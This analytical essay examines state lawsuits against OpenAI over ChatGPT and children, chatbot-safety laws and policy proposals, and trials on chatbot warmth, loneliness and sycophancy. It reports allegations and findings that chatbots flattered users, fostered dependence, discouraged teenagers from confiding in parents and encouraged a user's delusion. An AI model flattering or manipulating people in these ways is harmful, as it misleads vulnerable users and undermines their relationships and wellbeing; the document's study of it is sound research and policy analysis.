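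On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the complaints and found that the states coordinated the suits, share the same lawyers and use large identical passages. The suits therefore don't represent independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

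The states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that the company claimed for its app. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. The deception claim could succeed even if ChatGPT affected teenagers and adults identically, because a parent who relied on a false assurance was misled either way. The data claim, however, depends on children's capacity for consent.

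The states raise susceptibility in their claims about manipulation. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the suits accuse chatbots of feigning compassion while preying on teenagers and "the vulnerable". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Chat logs could be evidence of whether ChatGPT did this, but not of whether teenagers are more likely than adults to comply.

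OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media tested that version in October and rated it an "unacceptable risk", reporting that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. This supports the states' doubts, but the test, like the organisation's earlier ones, measured only the product's replies.

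### How statutes define vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making susceptibility part of a legal test. Article 5(1)(b), in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of "materially distorting" a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator does not have to show that the company intended the distortion or the harm, or run an experiment with a comparison group of adults.

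The list of grounds is narrower than the public debate. Age clearly covers children, and disability could cover some people with mental illness. Loneliness is not listed, and a lonely 40-year-old who is healthy and financially stable would be hard to fit under any of the three grounds.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, relies on several senses of vulnerability. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. This requirement addresses severity. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, which addresses exposure. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Those rules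 can rest on severity and consent, as older laws on sex and children do.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis protocol and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. New York requires the reminder for all users, including adults, while the other state requires much the same reminder mainly for a group it considers vulnerable.

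A legislature can defend an age limit without claiming that children are more susceptible to AI influence. As with a minimum age for contracts or gambling, it may think that damage lasts longer when it comes early in life, or that children cannot weigh the risks.

### Bans, parental controls and a duty of care

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026. That month the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to many of them in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that each new technology prompts a reflex to "protect the children", and that legislators are copying measures that failed with social media. She opposes bans for all minors, age checks for all users, content restrictions and legal time limits. In her view, these measures rely on vague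 definitions of harm and a story about addiction, and they inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. She also warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat.

Ambrose supports some regulation. She says that recent child suicides, shootings and cases of radicalisation show a clear need for it, and she wants rules on conversations about suicide and more money for research. Her main alternative is a "child flag", which a parent would set once on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content, without collecting identity documents from everyone. She also wants parental controls that are easy to find and understand.

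These measures are cheap and protect privacy, but they work best for children whose parents are paying attention. Kim and colleagues found that children who preferred the warmer chatbot had poorer family relationships. The study did not show that these children are more at risk, but if they are, parental controls would be least effective for the families that most need them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued for a legal duty of care in November 2026. Its analyst Allie Maloney wants Congress to require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for child safety and publish the results. She points out that no federal law specifically requires such testing and that companies can drop voluntary commitments when they become inconvenient. Teenagers may also switch to chatbots with fewer safeguards without their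 parents knowing, which is a problem for Ambrose's reliance on parents.

Maloney says that features such as memory and personification exploit young users' developmental vulnerabilities. Her source for those vulnerabilities is a 2006 journal article that long predates today's chatbots, so her claim has the same gap as the psychologists' argument. But her proposal doesn't depend on the claim, because a company can foresee that some 14-year-olds will mention suicide to its chatbot, and can check how the chatbot replies, without knowing whether these teenagers are more suggestible than their parents.

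Judge Conway had already accepted, for the purposes of Garcia's claim, that releasing a risky chatbot could create a duty of care. But a family can usually enforce that kind of duty only after someone has been harmed, and must then prove the cause. Maloney's version would apply before release. Its weakness is the word "reasonable", which could lead a cautious company to exclude all minors, producing the ban that Ambrose opposes. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying the tests a company must run, starting with conversations about suicide, where Ambrose and Maloney both want rules.

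## Experiments on loneliness, distress and differences between groups

Psychologists claim that lonely and distressed people, as well as teenagers, are especially susceptible to AI influence. In its advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, the American Psychological Association calls chatbots "powerful amplifiers of pre-existing vulnerabilities". If that is right, trials should find that chatbots have a larger effect on people who are already lonely or unwell than on others.

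The advisory suggests how this might happen. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask for reassurance, and a chatbot will keep supplying it. Agreeable replies may strengthen the beliefs of someone prone to delusions. For isolated people, the APA fears "single-person echo chambers", in which a human-like, personalised and always available chatbot takes the place of friends. It also thinks people in poor or rural areas might come to depend on chatbots because they have little access to therapy. This concern would apply even if rural users responded to chatbots exactly as city-dwellers do, because it is about their access to other help. For people in crisis, the APA's main worry is that a chatbot's ability to manage an emergency is "limited and unpredictable".

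These mechanisms are plausible, but the advisory also calls for research to identify which groups are "uniquely vulnerable to AI-related harms", so its list of groups is best read as hypotheses.

### A month of daily conversations

Two large trials followed adults through four weeks of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot version (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence (needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when it is unavailable).

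The March 2025 version of the paper reported several differences between the conditions, such as slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The later result is safer to use because the March analysis adjusted for how long people talked each day. People talked longer to the voice chatbots, so this adjustment could itself have created differences that the chatbots' design did not cause.

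In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including more loneliness and dependence. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and topic but not the amount of use, so this is a correlation. Someone having a bad month may both chat more and feel lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the fall. Use was light, at about five minutes a day on average and 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

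Loneliness at the start was the strongest predictor of loneliness at the end, as one would expect over a month even without chatbots. People who attach strongly to others, or who avoid their own emotions, ended up lonelier than their starting scores predicted. Those who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent. Older participants were slightly more likely to become dependent, contrary to the usual worry about younger people. These findings come from exploratory analyses of people who all had a chatbot, so they can't separate a trait's effect on loneliness in general from its effect on how people respond to chatbots.

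A few of the March analyses tested whether the type of chatbot mattered more for people with high starting scores. Among people who began more dependent, the engaging voice led to less dependence than text did, and personal conversations led to less dependence than a free choice of topic. This is the opposite of what we would expect if warmth and intimacy made already attached people more dependent. But the evidence is weak in either direction, because the researchers took the "starting" measure of dependence after a week of chatbot use, they made many such comparisons, and the later abstract reports no effects of condition.

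Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner more sharply. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to create five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to very warm. They enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed government policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

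The table gives the difference between people with relationship-seeking versions and people with relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
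| Social health after a month (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Kirk and colleagues call the first outcome "separation distress", but they measured it with a single question that sounds less clinical than that. Still, the warmer chatbots made people want more of their company and did not measurably improve their health. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far from that level of warmth. The researchers compared these chatbots with ones they had deliberately made cold, so making an ordinary assistant somewhat warmer would probably have an effect smaller than 6 points.

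The APA advises developers to make chatbots less human-like and limit their memory, among other things. In the trial, the chatbot's manner clearly affected attachment, but its memory made little difference.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it, a combination that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. Relationship-seeking chatbots produced about one more case for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding ones. Warm chatbots discussing emotions produced one more case for every 11 people than cold ones discussing policy. The classification counts even slight changes in liking and sadness, so most of these people probably did not have a serious problem.

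The main paper gives no results by initial loneliness or distress, so it does not show whether the one in 23 was lonelier to begin with. Kirk and colleagues repeated their analyses with controls for age, gender, disability and other characteristics, and the results held. But controlling for age still assumes that the chatbot changes older and younger people by the same amount, so it does not test whether the effect differs by age.

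Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, depression and anxiety before the trial and released their data, so a test on loneliness is already possible. The average effect on emotional health has a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The margin would be roughly twice as large, at 0.10, for the difference in effect between the lonelier half of participants and the other half, and about 0.17 for the difference between the loneliest tenth and everyone else. The trial could therefore rule out a large difference between the halves but might miss moderate harm to the loneliest people. The average effect could be zero despite such harm, for example if the loneliest tenth lost 0.18 standard deviations and everyone else gained 0.02.

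Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charity donations with the chatbot each week, to test whether it could sway them. Kirk and colleagues planned to report those results separately. The results would be more direct evidence than the attachment data on whether lonely people are easier to persuade.

### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

The APA's worry about isolated people assumes that a chatbot is a poor substitute for company. Li, Folk and colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester university students in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026). For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did. Only the students who texted a person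 became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to show empathy in return when they were talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else, which a chatbot doesn't let them do. The study did not test this explanation directly.

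The researchers chose first-semester students, who are adolescents by the APA's definition, because starting university puts people at risk of loneliness. The experiment therefore tested a group that many consider vulnerable, and it found neither harm nor lasting benefit from two weeks with a chatbot. It had no older comparison group, so it cannot show whether adolescents respond differently from adults. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

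Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. If so, lonelier people might respond more strongly to a chatbot and benefit more from it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found some support for this, as lonelier users gained more relief. But very lonely people also have more room to improve, and many would feel somewhat better a week later anyway, so a fair test would compare them with equally lonely people who have no chatbot.

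Correlational work suggests the opposite. Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), surveyed Character.AI users and found that those who used it for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they had little human support. But this may be because people with few friends use AI companions most when their lives are getting worse.

The findings can be reconciled if a chatbot lifts a lonely person's mood for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Whether it makes them more lonely probably depends on what it replaces. A student who skips dinner with friends to talk to Sam loses time with other people, while an 80-year-old with no visitors does not.

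### Flattery and personal traits

The best evidence on whether personal traits change a chatbot's influence comes from research on sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people in a 2025 preprint. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

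In the most realistic experiment, 800 American adults recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

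The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In those experiments, neither a warm, casual tone nor being told that the reply came from a human changed the effect of flattery on people's judgments. This is relevant to Kirk and colleagues' trial, where steering the model towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, so some of the apparent effect of warmth could be due to agreement.

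The experiments have no neutral comparison because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. They compared supportive replies with critical ones instead, so the one-point gap could come partly from the critical replies making people doubt themselves.

Kirk and colleagues only controlled for personal characteristics, but Cheng and colleagues also tested whether those characteristics changed the size of the effect. The effect of sycophancy barely varied with the traits they tested, which included demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. They concluded in the preprint that "anyone" can be susceptible, but changed this to "almost anyone" in the published version and reported two exceptions. In one experiment, sycophancy did more to convince people they were right if they had positive attitudes to AI. In another, it had stronger effects on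 people who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers measured this perception after people had read the reply, so the sycophancy may have partly caused it.

The finding about attitudes suggests that people who like AI are a vulnerable group, though few campaigners mention them. It would also strengthen the APA's argument about trust if teenagers turn out to view AI more favourably than adults do. But the risk would then also apply to adults who trust AI, and would be lower for teenagers who are sceptical of it.

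"Almost anyone can be susceptible" is a fair conclusion about the average effect, but it does not mean that everyone is equally susceptible. In the live experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on how right participants felt ran from 0.81 to 1.26 points. If half the participants had some trait, the margin of error for the difference in effect between those with and without it would be about 0.45 points. The effect could therefore be nearly 50% larger in one group than in the other without the experiment reliably detecting it. The participants' average age was 36, the reported traits did not include loneliness or mental illness, and the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting people. These experiments are good evidence that flattery can influence ordinary adults, but they give little information about distressed teenagers.

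### People in crisis

Researchers usually keep people in acute crisis out of such trials. An ethics committee could hardly let them randomly assign a suicidal person to a chatbot they suspect of increasing suicide risk. Someone with psychosis may be unable to give informed consent. And if a participant gets worse, researchers have to step in, so the trial no longer measures what would have happened to that person alone at home. The APA wants experiments that include clinically vulnerable people. These are most feasible when researchers add a chatbot they expect to help to a patient's ordinary care, with clinicians watching. Such a trial can test whether a carefully designed chatbot is safe, but it can't measure how much harm a careless design would do.

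General trials have too few participants to measure the risk of rare, severe events, especially in vulnerable groups. Suppose that none of 981 participants has a severe event, such as a psychotic episode, in four weeks. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)⁹⁸¹. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/981, or 0.3%. A risk that high would mean about 30,000 severe events among 10 million similar users. If 50 of the participants were severely distressed and none of them had an event, the upper bound for that group would be about 6%. To show that the risk in such a group is below one in 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 severely distressed people and see no events.

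Researchers also have to be able to detect harmful events. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could press a button to report harm and end the session, and they used it only for technical problems. That is mildly reassuring, but a person whose delusion a chatbot is confirming may think the conversation is going well and so not report it.

Case reports can show how harm might happen. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and sleeping too little, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital with medication, but her psychosis returned after she stopped the antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants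 and kept using chatbots heavily. The report makes it credible that a chatbot can feed a delusion, which is the mechanism the APA proposes. It can't show how often this happens or whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. Doctors also have little reason to write up a patient with psychosis who used a chatbot and came to no harm.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. These figures show how many people had such conversations, not how ChatGPT affected them. Many would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have found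 it helpful to talk about them.

Companies could learn more by experiment. OpenAI, for example, could give a new model that it expects to be safer to a random share of users a few weeks early. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, groups of a million people would each include about 1,500 such users, enough to detect a change of roughly 10%. If the company also knew which users had shown such signs before the test, it could compare the new model's effect on them with its effect on everyone else. The comparison would cover only what people type, so it would miss anyone who stopped confiding in the chatbot because the new replies felt cold.
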